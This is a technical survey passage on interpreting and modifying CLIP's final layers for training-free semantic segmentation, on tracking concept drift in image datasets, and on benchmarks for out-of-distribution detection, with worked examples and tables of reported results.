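The rival approach changes how the last layers combine locations, without interpreting what any component represents. It began with MaskCLIP, which Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021) introduced in *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*. They first put CLIP's weights into a standard segmentation network and trained it on masks for some of the classes. The network did well on those classes and poorly on all others, which they attribute to the training having broken the link between CLIP's image and text vectors. So they left the weights unchanged and removed the query and key from the final attention layer. Each location then passes through the remaining matrices separately, and its output can be compared directly with the text vectors of the class names.

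Zhou and colleagues added two optional refinements to MaskCLIP. One averages the predictions of locations that have similar keys. The other drops every class whose confidence stays below 0.5 at all locations, because when the list of classes is long, many that are absent from a picture can still be predicted at some locations by chance. They also used MaskCLIP's rough, training-free maps to train a segmentation network called MaskCLIP+, which learned from human labels for some classes and from these maps for the others. On PASCAL Context, it reached an mIoU of 66.7% on the classes without human labels, against 20.7% for earlier methods under the same conditions.

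Self-self attention restores the exchange between locations in a different form. Ordinary attention compares one location's query with another's key. Self-self attention compares queries with queries, or keys with keys, so each location gathers information mainly from locations that resemble it. Suppose a picture has three locations with the following keys. The third column shows each location's score for "dog" on its own, and the last column shows the scores after key-key attention, without the usual scale factor.

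| Location | Key | Score alone | Score after key-key attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | (2, 0) | 8 | 5.5 |
| Dog's back | (2, 1) | 3 | 4.2 |
| Grass | (0, 2) | 0 | 0.5 |

The back now scores almost as high as the head, because the two have similar keys, while the grass stays near zero. These scores are suitable for a mask, which should cover the whole object, although CLIP doesn't use the new attention weights to compute its embedding. SCLIP, one of the best-known versions, sums query-query and key-key attention. ClearCLIP keeps only the query-query part and also removes the last layer's residual connection and MLP. SC-CLIP combines self-self attention with features from several layers and a detector for outlier tokens.

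Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Target Refocusing via Attention Redistribution for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, list results for these methods on the version of PASCAL Context with 59 classes:

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's unmodified image tokens | 11.2% | 5.7% |
| MaskCLIP | 26.4% | 13.0% |
| SCLIP | 34.1% | 25.2% |
| ClearCLIP | 35.9% | 31.5% |
| SC-CLIP | 40.1% | 40.6% |

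MaskCLIP does about as well on ViT-B/16 as the neuron-head method does on RN50x16, though the match is only approximate because the set-ups differ. Li and colleagues use 224 by 224 pixel windows on images with a shorter side of 336 pixels, and they put the class names into the standard ImageNet templates. Their images have 21 tokens along the shorter side, against 16 in the RN50x16 experiments. Still, the simplest method's scores on the two encoders differ by less than 4 points, and most of the gap between 26.2% and 40.1% comes from what later methods add on CLIP-ViT. Going from MaskCLIP to SCLIP adds 7.7 points on ViT-B/16, whereas going from MaskCLIP to self-self attention lowers the score by 0.6 points in Bu and Gandelsman's test on RN50x16.

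It is not settled why self-self attention fails on CLIP-ResNet. Zhou and colleagues point out that attention pooling computes a single query, from the average of all locations, so the queries of individual locations were never used in training. But the same is true of the last layer of CLIP-ViT, where only the class token's output reaches the embedding, and self-self attention works well there. A more likely reason is that CLIP-ResNet has no earlier attention layers, while in CLIP-ViT the image tokens exchange information in such layers, and the queries and keys of every token are used in training. Bu and Gandelsman name two related disadvantages. CLIP-ResNet shrinks the image by a factor of 32 instead of 16, and their own method can't use intermediate layers, which help many CLIP-ViT methods.

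A similar failure occurs with SigLIP, a relative of CLIP that pairs a vision transformer with attention pooling. Zhou, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, found that ClearCLIP's changes lower SigLIP's mIoU on PASCAL Context from 18.6% to 1.7% (this Zhou is not the Zhou of MaskCLIP). They attribute the drop to the pooling layer, which receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. That explanation doesn't apply directly to CLIP-ResNet, where the change is inside the pooling layer rather than before it. But both cases suggest that methods developed on CLIP-ViT can depend on its particular last layers.

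### Choosing heads and tokens by measured usefulness

Zhou, Jiang and Zhu's method, LHT-CLIP, selects individual attention heads whose outputs separate one class from another, without asking what word describes each head. They score a head by using the cosine similarity of its outputs for two patches of an image to predict whether the patches belong to the same class. A head scores well if same-class pairs nearly always have higher similarity than different-class pairs. They measured this on 1,000 labelled training images from each of several datasets. In ViT-B/16, which has 144 heads, they selected the ten with the highest average score.

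An earlier version of the paper, Zhou, Jiang and Zhu (2025), lists these heads. All ten are in layers 4 to 9 of 12, and seven are in layer 8 or below, outside the last four layers that Gandelsman and colleagues labelled with TEXTSPAN. The direct contributions of earlier attention layers hardly affect accuracy, so most of the heads that best group patches probably add little to the embedding directly, and labelling their direct contributions with words would not have identified them.

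LHT-CLIP uses the ten heads to build a similarity map between patches. It averages their outputs, computes the cosine similarity of every pair of patches, sets similarities below 0.7 to zero, and uses the remaining similarities to average the features of patches that belong together. In layers 10 and 11, the method also multiplies the incoming tokens by 1.1 and what the layer adds to them by 0.9, because Zhou and colleagues found that these layers blur the differences between classes while only slightly improving the match with text. It also replaces tokens they call abnormal.

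An abnormal token draws attention from nearly every location in the image, whatever is visible there. Its vector has a few very large entries and little else. Zhou and colleagues detect this with the Hoyer score, which for a vector *x* of *D* numbers is

$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{D} - \|x\|_1 / \|x\|_2}{\sqrt{D} - 1}$$

where $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values and $\|x\|_2$ the length. For (1, 1, 1, 1) the score is 0, and for (4, 0, 0, 0) it is 1. The method replaces tokens that score above 0.5 with the average of their normal neighbours. Abnormal tokens from different positions, layers and even images have cosine similarities above 0.98 with one another, so they can't contain much information about any particular picture.

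With all three changes, the mIoU on PASCAL Context rises from 34.5% to 37.6% for SCLIP and from 35.8% to 38.8% for ClearCLIP. The heads were chosen using labelled images from this dataset, which gives LHT-CLIP some advantage here, but ClearCLIP also gains 5.0 points on the street scenes of Cityscapes, which was not used to choose them. SigLIP improves too, from 18.6% to 23.1% on PASCAL Context. This April 2026 comparison also includes three segmenters that were trained without pixel labels, and the best of them, TCL, reaches 30.3% on PASCAL Context. It has no figure for segmenters trained with pixel labels.

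The heads account for a modest part of the gain, and their exact number matters little. Adding ten heads to SCLIP without the other two changes raises the mIoU on PASCAL Context from 36.0% to 37.0%. (This SCLIP starts higher because it also lacks the last layer's residual connection and MLP.) Using 30 heads gives 37.1% and using 50 gives 37.0%, so a third of all heads does as well as the best ten. Using all heads of layer 8 gives 36.4%. The paper doesn't test randomly chosen heads. A broad selection of neuron-head pairs also did well, but unlike with those pairs, a very narrow selection does equally well in LHT-CLIP.

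RF-CLIP, a method by Li and colleagues, targets tokens that attract too much attention, which they call distraction tokens. In ViT-B/16, they found that these tokens have extremely large values in eight of the 768 channels, and that the eight channels are the same in three datasets. RF-CLIP flags a token if one of these channels holds more than 5/768 of the token's total, five times an equal share. It then moves 70% of the attention that flagged tokens receive to tokens that seem to belong to the foreground. For example, if a location's attention is 0.5 on a flagged token, 0.2 and 0.1 on two patches of a dog, and 0.2 on grass, these values become 0.15, 0.43, 0.22 and 0.2. RF-CLIP also smooths the flagged tokens' values in the eight channels by averaging over their neighbours.

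On PASCAL Context with ViT-B/16, RF-CLIP reaches 39.8%, just below SC-CLIP's 40.1%. A further step that refines the outlines raises RF-CLIP's score to 41.4%. As a control, Li and colleagues smoothed ten random tokens, which lowered the average mIoU on four other benchmarks from 32.9% to 31.6%. Smoothing the flagged tokens instead raised it to 34.0%, so the gain depends on which tokens are smoothed. Deleting the flagged tokens reduced the average mIoU to 1.4%, so CLIP evidently relies on them even though they describe nothing at their own location.

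The two papers differ on what the tokens do. Zhou and colleagues think they mainly act as a constant offset that helps align images with text. Li and colleagues think they take attention that belongs to the foreground. Their evidence is that average mIoU rose to 34.2% when the freed attention was given to the class token and to 38.2% when it was given to the foreground tokens. This comparison shows where the attention is most useful for segmentation, but it is weaker evidence about the tokens' role in CLIP, so both accounts could be true.

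Zohra, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try a more general remedy in *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP*. Softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, gives every token a positive weight, so the many irrelevant tokens each contribute a little. Zohra and colleagues replace softmax in the last layer with a function called entmax, which sets low weights to exactly zero. In its most extreme form, the weight of token *j* with score $s_j$ is $\max(0, s_j - \tau)$, where the threshold $\tau$ makes the weights sum to one. For scores of 2, 1.5 and 0.2, softmax gives weights of 0.56, 0.34 and 0.09, while this form gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The paper uses a milder form, close to softmax.

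Their results on PASCAL Context with ViT-B/16 depend on the kind of attention:

| Attention in the last layer | Softmax | Entmax |
|---|---|---|
| Query-key (the original) | 8.1% | 10.3% |
| Key-key | 18.9% | 21.0% |
| Query-query | 21.8% | 27.8% |
| Value-value | 28.4% | 27.0% |

These scores come from a single pass over each image at a shorter side of 448 pixels, and shouldn't be compared with scores from sliding windows. Zohra and colleagues find that entmax helps most where attention spreads widely over other classes, and that value-value attention in ViT-B/16 leaves it little to remove. Randomly dropping the same number of tokens had no effect on the original attention, so the gain depends on which tokens are dropped. But no sparse variant in the table beats plain value-value attention with softmax. In ViT-L/14, whose attention is more diffuse, entmax also improved value-value attention,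 from 16.3% to 20.2%.

### Attention sinks and register neurons

CLIP-ResNet has a similar concentration of attention, known as an attention sink. Bu and Gandelsman found that in every image, the class token attends extremely strongly to the last image token, which is the bottom right corner of the grid if the network reads the grid row by row. They found no outlying values in that image token, unlike in CLIP-ViT. The sink's position may therefore come from the positional embedding, which is the same for every image, though they don't test this.

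In vision transformers, one remedy is to train the model with registers, extra tokens that don't represent any patch and can absorb the surplus attention. A later method avoids retraining by changing the activations of the few neurons that cause the sink, called register neurons. To find such neurons in CLIP-ResNet, Bu and Gandelsman set each neuron to zero in turn and measured the change in attention on the last token across 1,000 ImageNet images. Fewer than 18 of the 3,072 neurons had a clear effect.

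Intervening on these neurons raised the mIoU on PASCAL Context by 0.36 points with *k* = 100, to roughly 20.4%. With more pairs, the gain was negligible or became a loss. Bu and Gandelsman think that choosing the neurons in a better way might improve this. But there may not be much to gain, since the sink occupies only one of the 144 locations in each window. It lowers the attention weights at the other locations, but if it lowered them by the same factor in every head, all classes would lose the same proportion of their score and the highest-scoring class wouldn't change. In CLIP-ViT, abnormal tokens can do more damage, because every image token attends to them in layer after layer and absorbs some of their content.

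## Case studies of drift in a dataset over time

A segmentation map shows where a concept appears in one image. To track a concept through a dataset over time, researchers score how strongly it is present in each image and average the scores for each period. Two studies have done this with the same photographs of cars, one using words fitted to the final embedding and the other using neuron-head pairs.

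### Word weights by model year

*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2024) describes the first study. SpLiCE rewrites CLIP's image embedding as a sum of a few word vectors, without using the model's internal components. Its vocabulary consists of 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases common in the captions of LAION-400M, a large set of images and text from the internet.

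CLIP's image vectors and text vectors lie in separate regions of the joint embedding space. Bhalla and colleagues therefore subtract the average image vector from each image and the average word vector from each word, and rescale the results to length 1. If *z* is the image vector after this step and the columns of *C* are the word vectors, SpLiCE looks for the weights *w* that minimise

$$\|Cw - z\|^2 + 2\lambda \sum_j w_j, \qquad w_j \ge 0$$

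The first term measures how badly the words reproduce the image. The second, scaled by λ, pushes most weights to exactly zero, leaving 10 to 30 words in practice. Bhalla and colleagues rule out negative weights because most concepts, such as "tiger", have no opposite. This avoids the negative words that make matching pursuit's labels hard to read.

The study uses Stanford Cars, a fixed collection of photographs, and sorts them by the car's model year, from 1991 to 2012. It doesn't follow images as they arrive. For each year, Bhalla and colleagues calculate what share of the total word weight goes to "yellow" and to "convertible". For example, if a photograph gets weights of 0.10 for "car", 0.05 for "yellow" and 0.05 for "road", the share for "yellow" is 25%. They plot these shares next to the true percentages of yellow cars and convertibles and find that the trends generally match, including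 a rise in brightly coloured sports cars in the early 2000s. They judge the match by eye rather than with a correlation. They also point out that the weight share has no meaningful unit, so it can't be read as a percentage of cars.

The weight SpLiCE gives a word depends on which other words it uses. Bhalla and colleagues find that nouns dominate, and suggest that a noun can replace an adjective, as "lemon" covers both "yellow" and "fruit". If yellow taxis became more common, the weight on "taxi" might rise while the weight on "yellow" stayed flat. SpLiCE can also give weight to a word when the thing it names is absent. In ImageNet's kimono class, "doll" was the seventh most common concept, although every picture showed a real person. An increase in kimonos could therefore look like an increase in dolls.

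A second, less prominent study in the same paper compares the training, validation and test sets of Waterbirds. The training set mixes birds and backgrounds in different proportions from the other two sets, which have similar mixes. For landbirds, the word weights of the training set were at a distance of 0.0182 from those of either other set, while the validation and test sets were only 0.005 apart. The smaller distance gives a rough idea of how large a difference to expect without a shift, a baseline that the car study lacks. The word with the most weight for landbirds in the training set was "bamboo", at 0.0196 against 0.0007 for waterbirds. In the other two sets, its weights for the two classes were nearly equal, at 0.010 and 0.008. SpLiCE found this difference without anyone having to think of "bamboo" beforehand, although Bhalla and colleagues already knew that the sets differed.

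### The same cars with neuron-head pairs

Bu and Gandelsman repeat the car study with RN50x16's internal parts in place of fitted words:

1. Rank all neuron-head pairs by cosine similarity with the concept, as for segmentation, and keep the top five.
2. For each image, measure the length (the norm) of these pairs' contributions and divide it by the length of the whole embedding.
3. Average the result by model year and compare it with the true share of cars that fit the concept.

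If $T$ is the set of five pairs, the score of an image $I$ is

$$s(I) = \frac{\sum_{(n,h) \in T} \|r^{n,h}(I)\|}{\|M(I)\|}$$

Bu and Gandelsman don't specify whether they add the five lengths (as here), average them, or add the five vectors and then measure the length of the sum. Averaging the lengths would only rescale the curve, but adding the vectors first could change its shape.

An example with invented numbers shows how the score behaves. Suppose that the five contributions for a yellow car have lengths of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and that the embedding has a length of 10. The score is then 1.2/10, or 12%. Scores for twelve cars from three years might be as follows:

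| Year | Yellow cars | Other cars | Average score | True share of yellow cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 6%, 4%, 2% | 6% | 25% |
| B | 14%, 10% | 6%, 2% | 8% | 50% |
| C | none | 6%, 4%, 4%, 2% | 4% | 0% |

The average score rises and falls exactly with the true share, but its values are far from the share. A score of 12% also does not mean that the pairs make up 12% of the embedding. Contributions partly cancel, so the lengths of all the pairs' contributions add up to more than the embedding's length.

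On the real photographs, Bu and Gandelsman find that the scores follow trends similar to those in the true shares. They report an average point-biserial correlation of 0.85 for "yellow" and 0.71 for "convertible".

### Two readings of the correlations

A point-biserial correlation measures how closely a number goes together with a yes-or-no label. It is the ordinary Pearson correlation with the label written as 1 or 0, and it equals

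$$r = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average scores of the images with and without the label, $s$ is the standard deviation of all the scores, and $p$ is the share of images with the label. In year A of the example, the averages are 12 and 4, the standard deviation is 3.74 and the share is 0.25, which gives 0.93. Year B gives 0.89. Year C has no yellow cars, so the correlation is undefined.

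Bu and Gandelsman say they computed the correlation "between the two proportions" and "across applicable years". These descriptions are hard to reconcile. Both yearly proportions are continuous, so a correlation between them would not involve a yes-or-no variable. It would also produce a single number per concept, with nothing to average.

Perhaps they calculated a correlation over the images within each year, then averaged it over the years that contain both cars with the label and cars without it. In the example this gives 0.91. This method would explain the words "average", "point-biserial" and "applicable", but it wouldn't test whether the score tracks change from year to year. Suppose the cars from year C stand in front of yellow walls, which raises all their scores by 6 points. The average score for year C is now 10%, the highest of the three, although none of its cars are yellow. The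 correlation between score and true share across the years is −0.5, but the average correlation within years is still 0.91.

This reading also implies a remarkably good detector. If a tenth of the cars in a year are yellow and the scores vary equally within both groups, a correlation of 0.85 puts the groups' average scores more than five standard deviations apart. A gap that large would be surprising for pairs that Bu and Gandelsman describe as polysemantic.

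The reported values may instead be ordinary correlations across years that were mislabeled. The data cover at most 22 years, from 1991 to 2012, so even if each year counts as an independent observation, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.67 to 0.94 for "yellow" and from 0.41 to 0.87 for "convertible". Such correlations would support tracking directly, but with much less precision than the number of photographs suggests. The published curves are evidence of tracking in either case.

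### What else could move the score

Even a perfect correlation across these years wouldn't rule out other causes for a rise. A pair labelled "yellow" might also respond to taxi signs or autumn leaves. In the first version of the example, an average of 6% means that a quarter of the cars are yellow. If a new background raised the scores of the non-yellow cars by 2 points, the average would be 7.5%, and anyone using the old relationship would conclude that 44% of the cars were yellow.

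The score also doesn't depend on whether a contribution points towards the word or away from it. Bu and Gandelsman represent each pair by a principal component, whose sign is arbitrary, and they don't mention fixing the sign. One of the top five pairs for "yellow" could therefore push embeddings away from "yellow", perhaps because it responds to blue, and a rise in blue cars would then raise the score. Replacing the length of each contribution with its inner product with the text vector would solve this, because opposing contributions would count as negative. Dividing by the embedding's length also means that anything else that makes embeddings longer lowers the score.

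Both car studies also omit a more basic comparison, with plain text similarity. This baseline needs no decomposition. It would take the cosine similarity of each whole image embedding with "a yellow car", average it by year, and plot it next to the same true shares. Without this comparison, neither study shows that looking inside the embedding improves tracking. The studies also don't show which of their two methods is better, because Bhalla and colleagues give no correlation and use a different model. A comparison on one model should be feasible, since Bhalla and colleagues ran other SpLiCE experiments on a small CLIP-ResNet.

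Still, the pairs have an advantage over a general alarm, because a change in the score is linked to a particular word. Bu and Gandelsman also point out that one pass of an image through the network gives the contributions of all the pairs, so following another concept takes almost no extra computation. The car study used only five pairs per concept, while the best segmentation score required 20,000, too many to show much about any one of them. The car study is therefore a more direct test of whether a pair's direction matches a word.

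The test is small, however, and covers only one dataset and two concepts that SpLiCE had already used. The researchers started with a word and looked for pairs that matched it. Someone who doesn't know what has changed must instead start with a pair whose contribution has risen and find a word that describes it. That requires the labels from matching pursuit, which include "cnn" for a pair that responds to pictures of people.

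### Describing a difference nobody has named

*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) approaches the open-ended problem without using a model's components. It introduces VisDiff, which takes two sets of images and looks for descriptions that fit the first better than the second. An image-captioning model describes 20 images from each set, and GPT-4 proposes differences based on the captions. After repeating this with several samples, VisDiff uses CLIP to calculate the similarity of every image in both sets to every proposed description. It then ranks the descriptions by how well these similarities separate the sets, measured by AUROC, and discards those that fail a t-test at the 5% level.

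To test VisDiff, Dunlap and colleagues assembled 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. In one of the 50 hardest pairs, one set shows people practising yoga in the mountains and the other shows people meditating there. GPT-4 scored VisDiff's descriptions of the differences, giving half a point for a partial match, and its scores correlated at 0.80 with the average of four human annotators. On the hardest pairs, VisDiff scored 61% for its first description and 80% for the best of its first five.

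In this test, ranking the proposed descriptions by plain CLIP similarity scored 61% on the hardest pairs, while asking a vision-language model whether each image fitted the same descriptions scored 38%. Dunlap and colleagues attribute the gap to CLIP's continuous scores, which carry more information than yes-or-no answers. CLIP's strong result makes the missing baseline in the car studies look more serious.

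They also tried a shortcut similar to monitoring averages, in which they subtracted one set's average embedding from the other's and had a language model describe the result. This scored 68% on sets that differ mostly in style, such as paintings and photographs, but only 12% on the hardest pairs. Their explanation is that subtracting "an image" from "clipart of an image" leaves "clipart", whereas subtracting "dog" from "cat" leaves nothing meaningful. "Yellow" and "convertible" are attributes that a car either has or lacks, so they may be among the easier changes to track.

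Real drift is usually partial, and one experiment by Dunlap and colleagues comes closer to that. They swapped images between the two sets until one contained 70% of the first kind and 30% of the second, and the other contained 30% of the first and 70% of the second. The score for the first description fell from 63% to 49%. With completely mixed sets it was close to zero, as it should be. But the difference between 30% and 70% is still much larger than, for example, a rise in yellow cars from 10% to 20%.

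VisDiff compared ImageNet with ImageNetV2, a later attempt to recreate it on which models are 11 to 14 points less accurate. Its top description of what distinguishes ImageNetV2 was "photos taken from Instagram". Dunlap and colleagues suspect a shift over time, because the original images all date from before 2012 and some of the new ones date from 2012 to 2014, when Instagram grew from 50 million to 300 million users. VisDiff also reported more men's gymnastics in ImageNetV2's "horizontal bar" class. On inspection, they found photographs there from the 2012 Olympics, which took place after the original images were collected.

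### Testing whether explanations have changed

VisDiff describes how the images differ, whether or not the difference matters to the model in use. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) instead compares how a model arrives at its predictions on old and new data. It uses tabular data and explains each prediction with Shapley values, which divide the difference between that prediction and the average prediction among the input features. Like the contributions to a CLIP embedding, these values add up to a known total.

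Their detector calculates explanations for a reference set and a new set, then trains a second model to tell which set an explanation came from. If the second model's AUC (the same measure as AUROC) is about 0.5, which is no better than chance, the detector reports no shift. Otherwise, the second model's coefficients indicate which features are responsible. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) uses the same AUC as the test statistic.

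An example from Mougan and colleagues shows why it can be worth testing contributions. A model predicts the product of two inputs, which are independent in the old data and have a correlation of 0.2 in the new data. Each input's own distribution stays the same. With 50,000 samples from each dataset, a standard test found no significant change in either input (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), but the same test on the Shapley values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. A test on both inputs together could also have found the change, so the comparison is somewhat biased towards explanations. In another example, two inputs exchange their ranges while their sum, the prediction, keeps the same distribution. Testing either input or the explanations would reveal the change, but testing the predictions would not. Something similar could happen in CLIP if the average similarity to "car" stayed constant while the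 pairs contributing to it changed. Text similarity alone would then miss a shift that could be detected from the pairs.

### What a dataset monitor needs

The car studies produce curves, and someone has to decide which changes in them are worth acting on. A monitor could make that decision by comparing a reference window of images from a period the user considers normal with a window of recent images. A two-sample test then calculates how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise if both windows came from the same distribution. A simple version shuffles the images between the windows many times and recalculates the difference each time.

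Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pair's score averages 4 for ordinary cars and 12 for yellow ones, with a standard deviation of 3 within each group. If the share of yellow cars rises from 10% to 20%, the average score rises from 4.8 to 5.6. With 1,000 images in each window, the standard error of the difference is about 0.18, and the p-value is about 0.00001. That would be very strong evidence of a change if the pair had been chosen in advance.

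Someone who searches all 147,456 pairs in RN50x16, testing each at the 5% level, would get about 7,400 false alarms even if nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.0000003. The rise in yellow cars would then go unreported, though it would pass with 2,000 images per window. A less conservative method is to record the largest difference over all pairs in each shuffle, and raise an alarm only if the real difference exceeds 95% of these maxima. This accounts for the fact that the 48 pairs of one neuron tend to rise and fall together. Repeating the test also adds false alarms. If the weeks are independent, a weekly test at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year without any shift.

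Adapting Mougan and colleagues' detector could avoid most of these tests. One could train a classifier to distinguish the reference window from the recent one by the pairs' contributions, and measure its AUC on images held back from training. This would be a single test for any change, after which the user could look for the pairs responsible. Held-back images are essential because there are far more pairs than images, so a classifier could separate the training images perfectly even if nothing had changed. Proposed descriptions also need to be checked on separate data. When Dunlap and colleagues compared two versions of an image generator, they proposed differences from one set of prompts and checked them on another.

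Neither car study reports an alarm threshold or a false-alarm rate. One could easily measure the false-alarm rate by repeatedly splitting the photographs from a single year at random into two windows, running the whole procedure, and counting how often it detects a shift. Mixing in known numbers of yellow cars would then show how small a change it can detect.

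## Benchmark tests of flagging individual shifted images

A detector for single images has to judge each one separately and can't average over thousands of images as a dataset monitor can. The usual test for CLIP treats ImageNet's 1,000 classes as normal and mixes in images from four other collections: iNaturalist (nature photographs), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures. None of the added images belongs to an ImageNet class, so the test covers only semantic shift. In all the results below, FPR95 measures how many shifted images the detector misses. A good detector has a low FPR95 and a high AUROC.

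### Detectors that use only CLIP's output

The simplest detector flags an image when its highest cosine similarity with any class name is low. This fails for images that match almost every name fairly well. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, therefore apply a softmax to the similarities. Their score, called maximum concept matching (MCM), is

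$$S_{\mathrm{MCM}} = \max_i \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

where $s_i$ is the image's similarity with the name of class $i$, $K$ is the number of classes and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature. They set $\tau$ to 1, whereas the scale factor of 100 in CLIP's own classifier corresponds to a $\tau$ of 0.01. CLIP's similarities differ so little that at $\tau = 1$ the score is close to $e^{s_{\max} - \bar{s}}/K$, where $\bar{s}$ is the average similarity. In effect, MCM measures how far the best match stands above the average match. On ImageNet with ViT-B/16, the softmax lowered FPR95 from 69.1% to 42.7%.

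MCM knows only the names of the normal classes. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, add $M$ words for other things and measure what share of the match goes to the known names:

$$S_{\mathrm{NegLabel}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\tilde{s}_j/\tau}}$$

Here $\tilde{s}_j$ is the similarity with added word $j$, and $\tau$ is 0.01. An example with invented similarities has three known classes and two added words:

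| | Dog | Cat | Car | Fern (added) | Anvil (added) | MCM | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a dog | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.354 | above 0.999 |
| Photo of a fern | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.338 | 0.023 |

The fern matches its closest known class better than the dog matches its own, so the simplest detector would rate the fern as more normal. MCM ranks the two correctly, but by a small margin. NegLabel separates them clearly because one of its added words fits the fern.

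Jiang and colleagues take their words from the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a lexical database. For each word, they measure the distance to the nearest known classes, ignoring the nearest 5% so that one odd class name can't rule a word out. They keep the 10,000 most distant words, split them into 100 groups, and average the scores calculated with each group. If a word happens to match a normal image, it affects only one group's score and lowers the average by at most 0.01.

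| Detector | Encoder | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | RN50x4 | 90.0% | 45.3% |
| MCM | ViT-B/16 | 90.8% | 42.7% |
| MCM | ViT-L/14 | 91.5% | 38.2% |
| NegLabel | RN50x16 | 93.4% | 29.5% |
| NegLabel | ViT-B/16 | 94.2% | 25.4% |
| NegLabel | ViT-L/14 | 94.5% | 24.8% |

Jiang and colleagues explain the gain with a simple model in which each added word independently matches a normal image with a small probability and a shifted image with a larger one. If the probabilities are 1% and 2%, then 100 words produce an average of 1 match for a normal image and 2 for a shifted one, with standard deviations of about 1 and 1.4, so the two counts overlap heavily. With 10,000 words, the averages are 100 and 200 and the standard deviations are about 10 and 14, so the counts barely overlap. Under this model, more words always help, but in practice FPR95 fell from 36.1% with 1,000 words to 25.4%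 with 10,000 and then rose to 31.7% with 50,000, because the extra words are closer to the known classes and so match more normal images.

The choice of words also matters. With 10,000 random words from WordNet, FPR95 was 34.7%, about halfway between NegLabel's result and the 43.9% that Jiang and colleagues measured for MCM.

Neither method needs training images. If labelled ImageNet images are available, a classifier trained on CLIP's features is a stronger baseline than MCM. In Ming and colleagues' comparison, such a classifier had an FPR95 of 35.9% on ViT-B/16 with the energy score, which combines the scores of all classes.

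The results also depend heavily on how much the shifted images differ from the known classes. When the known classes were the car models in Stanford Cars, MCM missed only 0.08% of the images from the same four collections. NINCO and SSB-Hard, two harder test sets for ImageNet, contain images much closer to the known classes. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) reports that MCM misses 85.1% of these on average, with an AUROC of 68.1%.

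### Adding image locations and earlier layers

A first step toward using CLIP's internal components is to use its image tokens. *GL-MCM* (2023) combines MCM with matches between the class names and CLIP's features at individual locations, which MaskCLIP had used for segmentation. This can help when the unusual object fills only part of the image.

Meza De la Jara and colleagues instead apply MCM at several depths. They take the features after an intermediate layer, apply CLIP's final normalization and projection, and compare the result with the class names. They then average the scores of up to five layers, always including the last. To choose the layers, they calculate the averaged scores of unlabelled normal images for each candidate combination, sort the scores into bins, and pick the combination with the lowest entropy:

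$$H = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b$$

where $p_b$ is the share of images in bin $b$. If all the images fall into one bin, $H$ is 0, and if they spread evenly over four bins, it is 1.39. The idea is that shifted images stand out more when normal images get similar scores. But a combination that gave every image the same score, including shifted ones, would also have an entropy of 0 and would detect nothing.

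In CLIP-ViT, projecting the class token after an intermediate layer gives a partial sum of the direct contributions, apart from the effects of normalization. The experiment tests whether these partial sums help detection, but it separates the contributions only by layer and doesn't label them.

The following table shows FPR95 on ViT-B/16. Meza De la Jara and colleagues report the first three rows, and Jiang and colleagues the last:

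| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 30.7% | 37.4% | 43.7% | 57.3% | 42.3% |
| GL-MCM | 17.4% | 30.8% | 37.6% | 55.2% | 35.3% |
| MCM with earlier layers | 16.0% | 45.6% | 35.7% | 25.5% | 30.7% |
| NegLabel | 1.9% | 20.5% | 35.6% | 43.6% | 25.4% |

Using earlier layers more than halves the misses on Textures but makes detection worse on SUN. In Meza De la Jara and colleagues' results, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 both improve most on Textures and iNaturalist. This contradicts their claim that the largest improvements are on SUN and Places, where they say early layers retain information about layout.

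The benefit also varies with the encoder. FPR95 fell from 45.6% to 29.0% on ViT-B/32 and from 45.2% to 41.6% on RN50x4, but only from 37.16% to 37.09% on ViT-L/14. On the harder NINCO and SSB-Hard images, FPR95 for ViT-B/16 fell from 85.1% to 74.8%, so it still missed about three in four shifted images.

Combining earlier layers with NegLabel lowered FPR95 from 25.4% to 23.8%. This 1.6-point gain is no larger than the variation between papers' results for plain MCM on ViT-B/16, which range from 42.3% to 43.9%. NegLabel's longer list of words may therefore already provide most of what the earlier layers add to MCM.

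Meza De la Jara and colleagues attribute CLIP's gains to two properties. The features change considerably from layer to layer, so different layers provide different information, yet many layers agree on the most likely class. Averaging works best when the sources are all informative but their errors differ. The class probabilities also sharpen gradually with depth in CLIP, whereas in ordinary ImageNet classifiers they stay almost uniform until the last layers.

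Not all models trained to match images with text have this property. SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder are also contrastive models, but their layers agree less and their gains are smaller or less reliable. Even within CLIP, the large ViT-L/14 hardly benefits.

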